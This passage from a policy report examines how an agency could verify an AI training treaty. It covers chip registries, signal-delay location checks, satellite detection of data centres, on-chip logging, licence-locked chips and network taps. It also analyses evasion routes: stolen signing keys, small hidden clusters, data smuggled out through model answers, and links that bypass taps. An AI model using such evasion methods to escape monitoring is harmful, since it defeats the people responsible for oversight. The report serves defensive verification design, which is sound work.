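Scher and Thiergart suggest that states report their chips to build the inventory, and that inspectors then visit to confirm the reports. Cameras or features in the chips would then be used to check that the chips stay in place. The Agency could compare the inventory with the manufacturers' records. If the records list a million chips sent to companies in B, and B declares 930,000 and proves that it scrapped 20,000, then 50,000 are unaccounted for.

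An amnesty would probably make the first count more complete. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, which means many owners there have broken no local law. They would have less reason to hide their chips if declaring them could not lead to American sanctions.

Chips sold before the register began will also make up a smaller share of computing power over time. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, then after two years these chips will account for 16 per cent of all the computing power ever sold, and after three years about 6 per cent. Their share would fall more slowly if the treaty itself slowed chip sales. But the treaty's limit is a fixed number of FLOP, so a falling share would not make the old chips less able to exceed it.

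### Checking a location by signal delay

Visiting every registered chip would take a very large staff. Signal delay offers a cheaper check. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its private key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 km per millisecond, and this one had to go there and back. If *t* is the total delay and *c* the speed of light, the distance *d* obeys

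*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2,

or 150 km for every millisecond.

If a server in Singapore contacts a chip registered in southern Malaysia and receives an answer after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away, because signals cannot travel faster than light. The chip cannot be in China, since southern China is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore and an answer from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which would reduce the limit to 400 km, but the Agency should use the speed of light unless it knows the route. Answers to several servers narrow the area further, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

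A fast reply proves that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away, because the connection may be poor. A chip that doesn't reply may be broken, switched off or in an undeclared data centre. Inspectors have to check such cases in person. CSET compared the available methods and similarly concluded that signal checks run by one central system, with physical inspections to follow up leads, would work better than video inspections, inventory software or asking owners to post chips in for examination.

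Theft of the private key is the main security problem. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could answer for the chip from another location. MIRI's *Summary* of their report adds that today's chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting it.

Verifying a treaty would also require more precise locations than export control does. US officials want to know whether a chip sold to Malaysia is now in China, and locating it to within a few hundred kilometres is often enough. The Agency would need to know whether a chip registered in one of B's data centres is now in another one 10 km away. The extra distance adds about a tenth of a millisecond of delay in fibre, and ordinary network traffic can easily hide a difference that small. Signal checks can therefore confirm which country or region a chip is in, but inspectors would have to confirm the building.

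### American law on chip location

The United States is close to requiring location checks on exported chips. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. The text contains the Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish report from the following day. Both chambers still had to vote on the bill at that point.

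The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports. Signal checks and periodic on-site audits are both options, so the law might not lead to signal checks. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, makes the sound objection that "periodic" does not mean "random", and that an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move chips before they arrive.

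Manufacturers have reportedly said different things in public and in private about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that the technology has been demonstrated on Nvidia H100s. Location-technology companies also support the bill, and its backers say that software on existing chips could track them as well as special hardware (*Bill that would mandate AI chip location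 tracking gains industry support*).

CSET expects location checks to have a "feasible but non-trivial" cost. It thinks they would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. It also recommends that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

Even a successful American system would cover only part of what a treaty needs. The Act applies only to chips that leave the United States, but 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is inside the country, according to customs and production data. The Act also does not cover Huawei's chips. The Agency could adopt the method, but it would still lack data on most American chips and on Chinese-made ones.

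### Looking for hidden sites

If some chips are missing from the register, the Agency has to look for where they might be running. The most developed method uses satellite images. Epoch AI has combined them with permits, news reports and company statements to build a public database of large AI data centres. By 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent range from 30 to 79 per cent (Epoch AI's *Methodology*). In September the figure was 44 per cent, across 86 sites (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*).

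Analysts recognise an AI data centre by its combination of rows of fans or cooling towers, rows of backup generators, and an electricity substation. They then use the cooling equipment to estimate power. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied. About 80 per cent of Epoch AI's power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors can be much larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. They first estimated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because they had mistaken one type of cooler for another.

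The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of computing equipment, with computing power equal to 81,000 H100s. An image from August 2026 showed coloured streaks left by turning fans, which meant that one building was in operation (Epoch AI).

The 46 per cent is not a detection rate, because Epoch AI usually hears of a site from the news or a company before it looks at any images, and none of these owners was trying to deceive an inspectorate. The other 54 per cent is not necessarily hidden, since the group concentrates on large sites and mostly on the United States. Measuring how well analysts can find secret sites would require a blind test in which they search a region for data centres whose locations only the examiners know.

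The main difficulty is finding small data centres. Epoch AI says that many sites below 100 megawatts are missing from its database and could add up to a significant amount of computing. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a whole data centre needs roughly twice as much power as its chips. B's 10,000-chip run would therefore take about 14 megawatts, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 320 chips would take less than half a megawatt. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* cautions that smaller data centres may be in existing buildings and lack the usual visible features. Some large data centres are also hard to assess from above. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

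Thermal images can help find undeclared data centres, since chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Wasil and colleagues think this heat is hard to hide, but they list underground sites and unusual cooling among the cases that remote sensing could miss. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers of checking.

Electricity records can reveal a data centre that looks like a warehouse from above. In principle, the Agency could also use a building's energy consumption to estimate roughly how many FLOP were computed there. But it would need meters or access to grid data, and Wasil and colleagues expect such coarse measurements to detect only large violations. Many factories also use 14 megawatts, so that level of use alone doesn't identify a data centre. A data centre with its own power plant or next to another heavy user may not stand out in the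 grid data.

Inspectors can use customs and financial records to trace chips before they are installed. If a region imports far more AI chips than its declared data centres can hold, inspectors have reason to visit. The American Blue Lantern programme, which Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent, checks buyers of military equipment before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. Banks can likewise report large or unusual purchases. These records are less useful for finding chips that B makes at home, or chips shipped lawfully to one country and then secretly on to another, as prosecutors allege happened in the Supermicro case. Foreign banks may also have no record of a government's payments to its own factories.

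Intelligence services can look for plans and people as well as buildings, and they need no permission. Their findings are hard to use in public, because A may not want to reveal how it got them. The Agency could avoid this problem by treating a tip from A as a reason to visit a site and basing its finding on what inspectors see there. The IAEA uses satellite images in a similar way, to assess what states have told it and to plan inspections. A treaty could also forbid states to interfere with each other's satellites and other technical means of observation, as the START treaties did.

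Whistleblowers might expose hidden data centres that all these methods miss, since every one has builders, electricians and engineers. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Three informants shared $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch, which settled the case for $415 million in 2016. American law protected them, but an engineer in a secret state project risks prison or worse and may have no safe way to contact the Agency. Regular interviews with staff would at least give everyone a chance to talk without having to ask for it.

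Most methods of finding undeclared data centres work less well on smaller sites, so combining them helps less than it might seem to. A half-megawatt cluster in an office building has few visible coolers, an unremarkable electricity bill, a modest purchase order and perhaps a dozen people who know about it.

### Training spread over many small sites

B may be able to split a large training run across small sites instead of using one large building. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, which normally requires much faster connections than the internet offers. Newer methods let each site carry out many updates alone and then exchange a compressed summary of the changes. This greatly reduces the traffic but makes training somewhat less efficient.

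Developers have shown that this works on a moderate scale. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. It reported that the chips were busy computing 83 per cent of the time when spread around the world and 96 per cent when all in the United States. The run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP by the formula 6 × *P* × *D*. That is six times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would require notice, but only about one five-hundredth of B's run.

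Introl, a company that sells data-centre services, reports a much bigger claim in *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. It says China opened a network in December 2025 that links computing centres in 40 cities and supposedly reaches 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl gives no example of a large model trained this way, but it would be unwise to design a treaty on the assumption that such training will fail. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that sites with around 5,000 chips each might carry out a large training run together.

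The Agency can calculate what this means for the smallest cluster worth registering. If unregistered clusters can have up to *k* chips each, the number of sites *n* needed for a run of *C* FLOP is

*n* = *C* / (*k* × *H* × *U* × *L* × *e*),

where *H*, *U* and *L* are again peak speed, utilisation and length in seconds, and *e* is the efficiency that remains after the run is spread out. With H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, a 90-day run and *e* = 0.8, the approximate numbers are:

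| Largest unregistered cluster | Sites for 10²⁴ FLOP | Sites for 10²⁵ FLOP | Sites for B's 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips | 25 | 250 | 780 |
| 100 chips | 4 | 40 | 125 |
| 1,000 chips | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| 5,000 chips | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A prover that takes a year instead of 90 days needs only about a quarter as many sites, and faster chips reduce the number further. MIRI's limit of 16 chips is therefore less extreme than it looks if the treaty forbids runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. With a limit of 1,000 chips, a prover could break that rule using a single unregistered site. If the treaty only requires states to declare runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, a limit of 100 chips might be enough.

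More sites also mean more chances of exposure. If the Agency has a probability *p* of discovering any one site, and the discoveries are independent, it finds at least one of *n* sites with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 2 per cent, this probability is 8 per cent for four sites, 40 per cent for 25 and over 99 per cent for 250. The 2 per cent is an assumption, and the discoveries are unlikely to be independent. Many of the sites would probably get their chips through the same dealers, and Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat smuggler can reveal earlier deals, so one discovery might lead to several others.

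A low limit has the drawback of covering many harmless owners, since a university department or a medium-sized company can afford sixteen H100s. The Agency could ask these owners for little more than serial numbers and an occasional random check, and keep continuous monitoring for clusters large enough to pose a concern on their own.

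## Remote monitoring by the chips themselves

Even with a complete register, the Agency would know where B's chips are but not what they are computing. The most direct way to find out is to have each chip record its own work. Baker and colleagues consider this the most transparent of their technical layers, because instruments outside the chip can only infer its code and data from traces such as power use. However, the record comes from a chip that B owns and may also have manufactured.

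### What the hardware can guarantee

Commercial products already contain the basic security features. iPhone hardware blocks unauthorised applications, and Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres (CNAS, 2024).

Secure boot controls what a chip runs when it starts. A small program fixed in the hardware loads the firmware only if an approved party has signed it. The firmware then checks the next layer of software in the same way. The approved party is normally the manufacturer, but Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to revoke the manufacturer's key and give the Agency this role. The Agency could then require system software that keeps records. Many chips let their owners switch secure boot off, so the Agency would also need to remove that option or be able to detect when an owner uses it.

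A chip signs its records with a private key, which it derives from secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into it. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key to show that the chip is genuine. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) warn in *Double Blind Evals* that this system fails if the secret numbers leak or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to certify chips.

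Remote attestation uses the private key to show what software is running. In the system that Trask and colleagues describe, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, and the processor signs the resulting list of hashes. The Agency would send a new random number with each request, and the signed answer would have to include it, so B could not reuse a report from a day when the chip was running the right software. A hash alone shows only that some fixed program is running. To identify the program, the Agency needs its source code and a way to compile it that always produces the same file, so that it can compute the expected hash itself. Manufacturers keep the code for the lowest layers secret, so users have to trust Intel or AMD about those.

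Confidential computing protects data during processing. The hardware creates a sealed area, called an enclave, and encrypts everything in its memory with a temporary key that outside software cannot read. Two parties can agree on a program, check by attestation that the enclave is running it, send it their secret data and receive only the result.

| Feature | Guarantee | Who can rely on it |
|---|---|---|
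| Secure boot | The chip starts only with approved system software | Whoever controls the approval key |
| Private key in hardware | A message comes from one particular genuine chip | Anyone who trusts the manufacturer's certificate |
| Remote attestation | The chip was running a particular program when it answered | Anyone who can compute the program's expected hash |
| Confidential computing | The operator of the machine cannot read the data during processing | The owners of the data |

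An enclave protects its users unless the operator and the manufacturer work together against them. A company that rents a cloud server can usually accept that risk. Under a treaty, though, B's government might control both the data centre and the chip factory.

### Snapshots of the weights

Shavit designed a logging system around these features. It works in four steps:

1. At a random moment, the firmware interrupts the chip and briefly freezes its work.
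2. It copies the shard of weights in the chip's memory to the host computer, and B keeps the copy in its own storage.
3. It hashes the shard. It then either saves the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the Agency trusts. If it sends the hash, the chip cannot resume until the server confirms receipt.
4. Later, the Agency asks B for the shard that matches the hash and for a training transcript that accounts for it.

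Saving the hash on the chip suits a military data centre with no outside connection, where inspectors would read it during a visit. Sending it gives the Agency evidence while the run is still going. In both cases, checking B's transcript against the hash is difficult in itself.

Because the snapshots happen at random times, B cannot swap in harmless weights just before each one. It would have to keep them in memory all the time, and then the chip could not train anything else.

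The pauses slow down training. The chips exchange results at every update, so a pause in one can hold up all the others. Shavit assumes 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, so B's 10,000 chips would take about 1,000 a day. He does not say how long a pause would last, but if each took one second and stopped the whole run, B would lose 1,000 seconds a day, or about 1.2 per cent of its computing time. With 100,000 chips, the loss would be about 12 per cent.

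Less frequent snapshots would reduce this delay. At Shavit's rate, a chip takes an average of nine snapshots during a 90-day run, and only about one chip in 8,000 takes none. At a third of that rate, 5 per cent of the chips would take none, which the Agency could probably tolerate in a large run. A central server could also coordinate the pauses, but Shavit points out that B might then swap the weights before passing on the server's signal.

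The firmware also needs the location of the weights in memory, which differs between training programs. Shavit suggests that the chip could log the compiled code and the memory regions B has named, so that the Agency can later check them against the source code. A more intrusive option is for a trusted server to check and sign B's code before the chips will run it.

A harder problem is that AI chips also do other scientific work, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to recognise training. He therefore accepts that some chips would have to be exempt, so the guarantee would cover only the rest. If B exempted 2,000 H100s for climate research, those chips could instead perform 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training in a year at 40 per cent utilisation, well above the EU threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that used measurements such as power consumption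 and memory traffic to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But the classifiers were tested in cooperative cloud environments, and nobody has systematically measured their accuracy when the operator is trying to disguise the work.

Finally, B might install the logging firmware only shortly before an inspection. To prevent this, chips would need to attest to their firmware throughout the year and block rollbacks to older versions without logging. Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics processors, so manufacturers can restrict chips in this way. However, a state is a more capable opponent than most miners.

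### Certificates for whole workloads

Baker and colleagues propose workload certificates that would cover a whole job, whereas a snapshot records a single moment. The chips would sign a statement that a particular model came from particular code and data, or that a particular model produced a particular text.

When B loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference and where the weights and data will be. The system software compares this declaration with the code and with the movement of data between chips. In training, for example, the chips repeatedly combine their results to update the weights, so the software should detect that pattern in the region B has named. It then signs either its own verdict or a log for the Agency to analyse later under protection. The software must monitor activity inside the cluster because output that looks harmless could contain the encoded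 weights of a forbidden model.

B would have a motive to withhold an unfavourable certificate. One safeguard is a counter in each chip that goes up by one with each certificate and can never go down. If a chip's counter is at 412 and B hands over 411 certificates from that chip, one is missing.

Another option is to record the chip-hours on each certificate and compare the sum with the total available. B's 10,000 chips can work 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If B declared that its run had lasted only 28 days, the certificates would cover 6.7 million chip-hours and B would have to explain the other 14.9 million. The Agency could do this without knowing the chips' utilisation.

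Chips could also help to measure utilisation. The H100 already has counters for FLOP, memory accesses and power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these as the cheapest basis for a compute meter but also the weakest against a dishonest owner, because they are meant for debugging and can be accessed by firmware. The paper cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work started in January 2027, they would come into general use sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035.

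A limited version of workload certificates already exists as open-source software. Baker and colleagues list the full version as an open problem, mainly because B could write its code so that the weights and data are hard to identify.

### Chips that stop without a licence

Snapshots and certificates do not help the Agency with an undeclared data centre, because B would never hand over the records. A licence-locked chip needs regular approval from outside, so it would stop working there. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes how to build one.

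Petrie proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, across each chip. A block generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever issues the licences. The issuer signs the number and returns it, and if the signature is valid, the block adds to a stored allowance. Every operation uses up some of the allowance, and when it runs out, the block shuts off the part of the chip it controls. The chip has to stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of the area of an H100.

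If the Agency renewed licences only for chips with complete certificates, a secret data centre would soon become useless. Withholding licences would work only for chips built with the locks. Baker and colleagues note that the Agency would still have to find the older chips and every factory that makes new ones.

A rival could use the same mechanism to shut down B's AI industry in a crisis. An accident that destroyed every copy of the licensing keys could do similar damage, because the chips would stop permanently. A thief with the keys could issue unlimited licences. Petrie recommends keeping backups of the keys in several places, using licences that expire within days, and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to issue one.

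Such a rule does not solve the problem if A and B are the only parties. If both must sign, A can shut down B's chips by refusing. If one signature is enough, B can license its own violations. The Agency could hold a third key, with any two of the three enough for a licence. A alone could not then shut down B's chips, but B would depend on the Agency to remain neutral.

Baker and colleagues offer a milder arrangement. A small group of B's own chips would issue the licences, and the Agency would monitor all communication with those chips. The Agency would see every licence but could not refuse one, so it could detect a violation but not stop it. B could keep spare licensing chips in secure storage in case of sabotage. A rival state seems far more likely to accept this arrangement than one that gives the Agency the power to stop violations.

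### What exists in 2026

Nobody has built a working system of this kind for treaty verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) concludes that the mechanisms most useful for treaties, including compute meters and built-in enforcement, are also the least mature. Confidential computing is much more mature. Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics processor to support it, and according to Baker and colleagues, Huawei, Graphcore and Google have also implemented or announced versions for their AI chips.

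In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tested a secure enclave with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that an enclave with an H100 ran a test in which neither side had to give the other its model or data. The test used stand-ins for both, the old public model GPT-2 and five rows from a biology dataset. With everyone on one call, designing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which computation took 71 seconds. Most of the time went on getting two organisations to agree on what to run, and two rival governments would be unlikely to agree faster.

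A later trial used real secrets. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outside evaluators had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing the model's weights or showing Google their questions. The evaluators were AVERI, an American research institute, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on confidential evaluations, which it expects to inform voluntary standards.

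In the Gemini trial, Google owned both the model and the cloud that hosted the enclave, so the evaluators were in a similar position to inspectors in B's data centre and had to rely on the processor manufacturers not to collude with Google. However, both sides wanted the trial to succeed, and they were testing a finished model, which is a different task from logging a training run on thousands of chips. The 2024 team also warned that in larger clusters, the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model, so B might object to using enclaves at that scale even if it is following the rules.

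### Reasons to distrust a chip

Researchers regularly find flaws in commercial security hardware. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel and AMD technology for confidential computing and related key protection. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Some products have improved, and iPhones are now much harder to break into than a decade ago, but a state could put far more resources into an attack than a student could.

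A serious flaw could cast doubt on earlier attestations as well as new ones, because the Agency might not know when B learned of the flaw. Manufacturers can often fix firmware with an update but usually cannot fix the hardware of a finished chip.

Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world's data centres now hold about five times as many AI chips. A sudden replacement is therefore unlikely. The Agency could instead require better security in new chips and use other methods for old ones.

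Both sides may also distrust the manufacturer. A could suspect that Huawei has built a way around the logging into its chips, while B could suspect that an American chip contains a hidden off-switch. The parties could disclose their designs and let experts take apart a random sample of chips layer by layer and examine them under an electron microscope. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so examining different layers of several copies at once would save time, but it would destroy more chips. If the chips matched the designs, that would show only that the factory had followed them, so the experts would also have to search the designs for hidden functions.

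Remote monitoring still depends on occasional inspections because B physically controls its chips. An early CNAS report on such mechanisms (2024) argued that where inspections are possible, it might be enough for tampering to leave permanent marks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends the same standard and compares it to IAEA practice.

### Choosing cryptography that can be replaced

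All these records depend on signatures that nobody can forge. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each company, while testing unreleased AI models, had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws are mathematical, so fixing software bugs would not remove them.

The companies did not name any algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. These newer schemes use different mathematics and should also withstand quantum computers. Both companies had expected to move their own systems to these standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

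It is unclear from the statement whether any AI chip uses the affected cryptography. But if B could forge the signatures in a verification system, it could fake attestations and log entries, or license its own chips. A treaty meant to last for decades therefore needs signature schemes that the parties can replace.

Petrie's main design shows how difficult this can be. It uses ECDSA, a widely deployed scheme, and fixes the public key in the circuit so that nobody can alter it, but nobody could update it either if ECDSA proved weak. To guard against this, Petrie advised building several kinds of block into each chip, some with quantum-resistant schemes and ideally some with no cryptography, so that if one scheme failed, the remaining blocks would still lock the chip.

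For attestation and logging, engineers could put the signature scheme in firmware and change it later through an update. But a chip accepts an update only after checking the update's signature, and part of that check is fixed in the hardware. This part should use a post-quantum standard from the start. Preferably it would require two signatures based on different mathematics, because in 2025 Petrie still described quantum-resistant schemes as under review. B and the Agency should both have to approve each update, since anyone who could change the scheme alone could install a weaker one.

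The Agency can protect its older evidence by collecting signed hashes as the chips produce them. If it filed a hash in March and somebody learns to forge the signature in September, the March entry is still good evidence, because the forger cannot add anything to the Agency's archive for March. A hash that stayed in B's data centre until September lacks this protection. A weakness in the hash function would be more damaging, because B might then be able to construct a harmless file that matches the hash of a forbidden one. Recording two hashes of every snapshot, made with unrelated functions, would guard against this with little extra work.

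## Remote monitoring by attached devices

Snapshots, certificates and licences all depend on a chip that B owns and that at least one side may distrust. Many designers have therefore moved the monitoring into separate devices, which inspectors would attach to the cables, power supply or memory of ordinary AI hardware.

### Reasons to monitor from outside the chip

Attached devices could be ready much sooner than secure chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from MIRI, aims for a system that engineers could build from existing parts and install within weeks or months. Its target cost is less than 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

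Engineers can also design such devices for security alone. A network tap only has to copy data and compute hashes, so it can be simpler than an AI chip, which has to be fast and flexible. The draft recommends a fixed circuit that never interprets the contents of the traffic. A suitable component is the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture, so a saboteur at the factory can't easily attack them.

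In Cankaya's draft, each side repeats the calculations on its own devices and the two compare results, so neither would have to trust the other's processors. This matters because experts can miss a hidden flaw even when they take a chip apart. Researchers have built such a flaw into a chip just by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, and it is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. The only parts that both sides must inspect are simple optical parts with no logic, such as a splitter made of two fused glass fibres.

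Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), which Petrie and others proposed in 2025, lie between the two approaches. A separate security processor beside the AI chip would check the chip's work against agreed rules, and a tamper-resistant case would enclose both. From there, the processor could check much more than a tap on an outside cable could, and it could block a forbidden job as well as report it. But A and B would both have to trust the processor and its case, which is the problem tap designs try to avoid.

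Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports that designers have mostly agreed on a first version made of devices outside the chip. He also wrote or co-wrote most of the detailed work on taps cited here, so that work has had less independent scrutiny than the number of papers might suggest.

### From a customer's question to a hash

Suppose a customer asks a model in B's data centre to summarise a contract. The model runs on a pod, a group of a few hundred chips, which can exchange data with the outside only over monitored cables. In Cankaya's working draft, the question and its answer leave a record in five steps:

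1. **Copying.** The question reaches the pod as pulses of light in a fibre. A splitter passes most of the light on to the pod and the rest to the tap. Another does the same with the answer on its way out.
2. **Hashing.** The tap divides the traffic into groups of packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and hashes each group. It does not distinguish the contract from the file transfers and maintenance commands on the same cable.
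3. **Checking by B.** The hashes leave on a separate fibre, which also has a splitter, so B receives everything the Agency receives. B computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and can confirm that nothing else is leaving the site.
4. **Storage.** B and the Agency both file the hashes and note when they arrived. B keeps the original traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and a list of which hashes belong to which job.
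5. **Challenge.** Later, the Agency picks some of the hashes at random. B must feed the matching traffic into an isolated room on its own site, where computers check it against the hashes and repeat the work.

If B cannot produce data that match a hash, it has failed the challenge, whatever the data were.

A group of packets can begin or end partway through the answer to a customer's request. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 150 packets per hash and two answers of 120 and 70 tokens, each token in its own packet. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so B must supply both to open it. Larger groups save storage but make each challenge more work. A single hash for a month's traffic would take little storage, but checking it would mean repeating the month's computing.

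Their paper also deals with messages that B might hide outside the content of the traffic. The sender can fill in some packet header fields fairly freely, and the gaps between packets can carry information too. The proposed gateway overwrites those fields with random values and sends the packets on a fixed schedule. To prevent either side from choosing the values, each commits to a number before both reveal theirs, and the gateway combines the two numbers.

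A tap on the outer cables makes it hard to take out a secretly trained model, because the model is a very large file. A trillion weights at 8 bits each take up a terabyte, which B would have to pass off as the output of declared work. The tap does not detect a calculation whose results stay inside.

An owner may still be able to smuggle data out in a model's answers. When inspectors repeat an answer, they currently have to tolerate small differences, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves about 0.1 bit per token unexplained. In their worst case, 200,000 chips answer customers at full speed and the owner controls every answer. The owner could then smuggle out about 40 megabits per second, or a terabyte in under three days. At the same rate per chip, B's 10,000 chips would need about 46 days. Inspectors could close this gap if they could repeat the work exactly.

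The scheme also fails if data can bypass the tap. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) states that taps must intercept all or almost all communication. The Agency would therefore need to monitor the building's perimeter, visitors and cabling continuously, and use sensors to detect radio and sound signals from the servers. Cankaya thinks keeping such leaks below kilobits per second is much more realistic than stopping them altogether. At one kilobit per second, a terabyte would take about 250 years to leave the building. But if B kept the forbidden model inside and used it there, the model's short answers could still get out.

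Confidential computing can interfere with taps. If the encryption keys never leave the chips, B itself cannot decrypt the recorded traffic to answer a challenge. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) suggests leaving tapped connections unencrypted and protecting customers' data by controlling what leaves the site. The internal connections in most frontier AI hardware are currently unencrypted, but Nvidia is moving towards encrypting them.

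### Why training is harder to tap

During inference, each copy of a model works alone, so a tap on a pod's outer cables can record every question and answer. Cankaya estimates that a pod of 256 Nvidia chips sends out 0.77 gigabits per second at full load, about as much as a fast home connection can carry. During training, pods must combine their results at every update, and the links available for this can carry 204.8 terabits per second per pod, about 270,000 times as much. The actual difference in traffic is smaller, because the inference figure is expected traffic and the training figure is maximum capacity, but the full training traffic would still be impossible to store.

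A tap on the outer cables would also record little of a training run. B could load its data, train for 90 days and then take out the weights, and nearly all the traffic in between would be on internal links.

Cankaya proposes putting splitters on all of those links and recording one at a time. An optical switch would choose the link at random, and B would not know which one. A captured piece of a training update depends on the model, the data and the moment in the run, so inspectors could check whether it fits B's training transcript. Recording 0.01 per cent of the capacity would produce about 20 gigabits per second, which a single FPGA should be able to handle.

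His estimates of the initial cost depend on where the taps are:

| Location of taps | What they would record | Cost as a share of the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Outer cables | Questions, answers, commands and files | Under 0.01% |
| Links to storage | Training data read and checkpoints saved | 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between chips | Random samples of the results that chips exchange | 0.2–1.5% |
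| Copper links inside racks | Exchanges between the closest chips | No estimate; at least a year before production |

Copper links are the main gap, because nobody can split an electrical signal the way a piece of glass splits light. A tap would have to read the signal electronically and send it on, which would probably require the manufacturer's help. The groups of chips joined by copper are also getting larger. Google's pods are difficult to tap internally because their optical fibres carry light in both directions at once, and the parts that separate the two directions and switch the signal weaken it so much that there is little to spare for a splitter. A pod can contain more than 9,000 chips, and Cankaya warns that an entire frontier training run could take place inside one without crossing a tap between pods. If those chips were only as fast as H100s, they would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about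 a month at 40 per cent utilisation.

Optical splitters also weaken the signal. Cankaya expects splitters that divert a tenth of the light to measurably increase failed connections across a large data centre, and even a brief failure can disrupt training. Engineers have not yet shown that splitters work reliably on the fastest links.

In replies to readers of the working draft, Cankaya says it probably makes sense to start with inference and rely on audits of finished models until methods for training are ready. This is a serious limitation for a treaty about training, but taps designed for inference can still help if B declares that its chips only serve customers. If the records account for nearly all the computing the chips could have done, B had little computing power left for secret training.

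### Power, heat and compute accounting

In compute accounting, the Agency compares the work B has declared with the work its chips could have done. For inference, the Agency can count the answers in the tap's records, rerun a sample on the same type of chip, and estimate how many chip-hours all the answers took.

This estimate must be quite accurate. If B's 10,000 H100s run for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, 5 per cent of their work is 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than MIRI's draft treaty allows for a whole training run. The Agency would have to account for about 97 per cent of the work to rule out such a breach. If the limit were 10²⁵ FLOP, the Agency could leave almost a third of the work unaccounted for.

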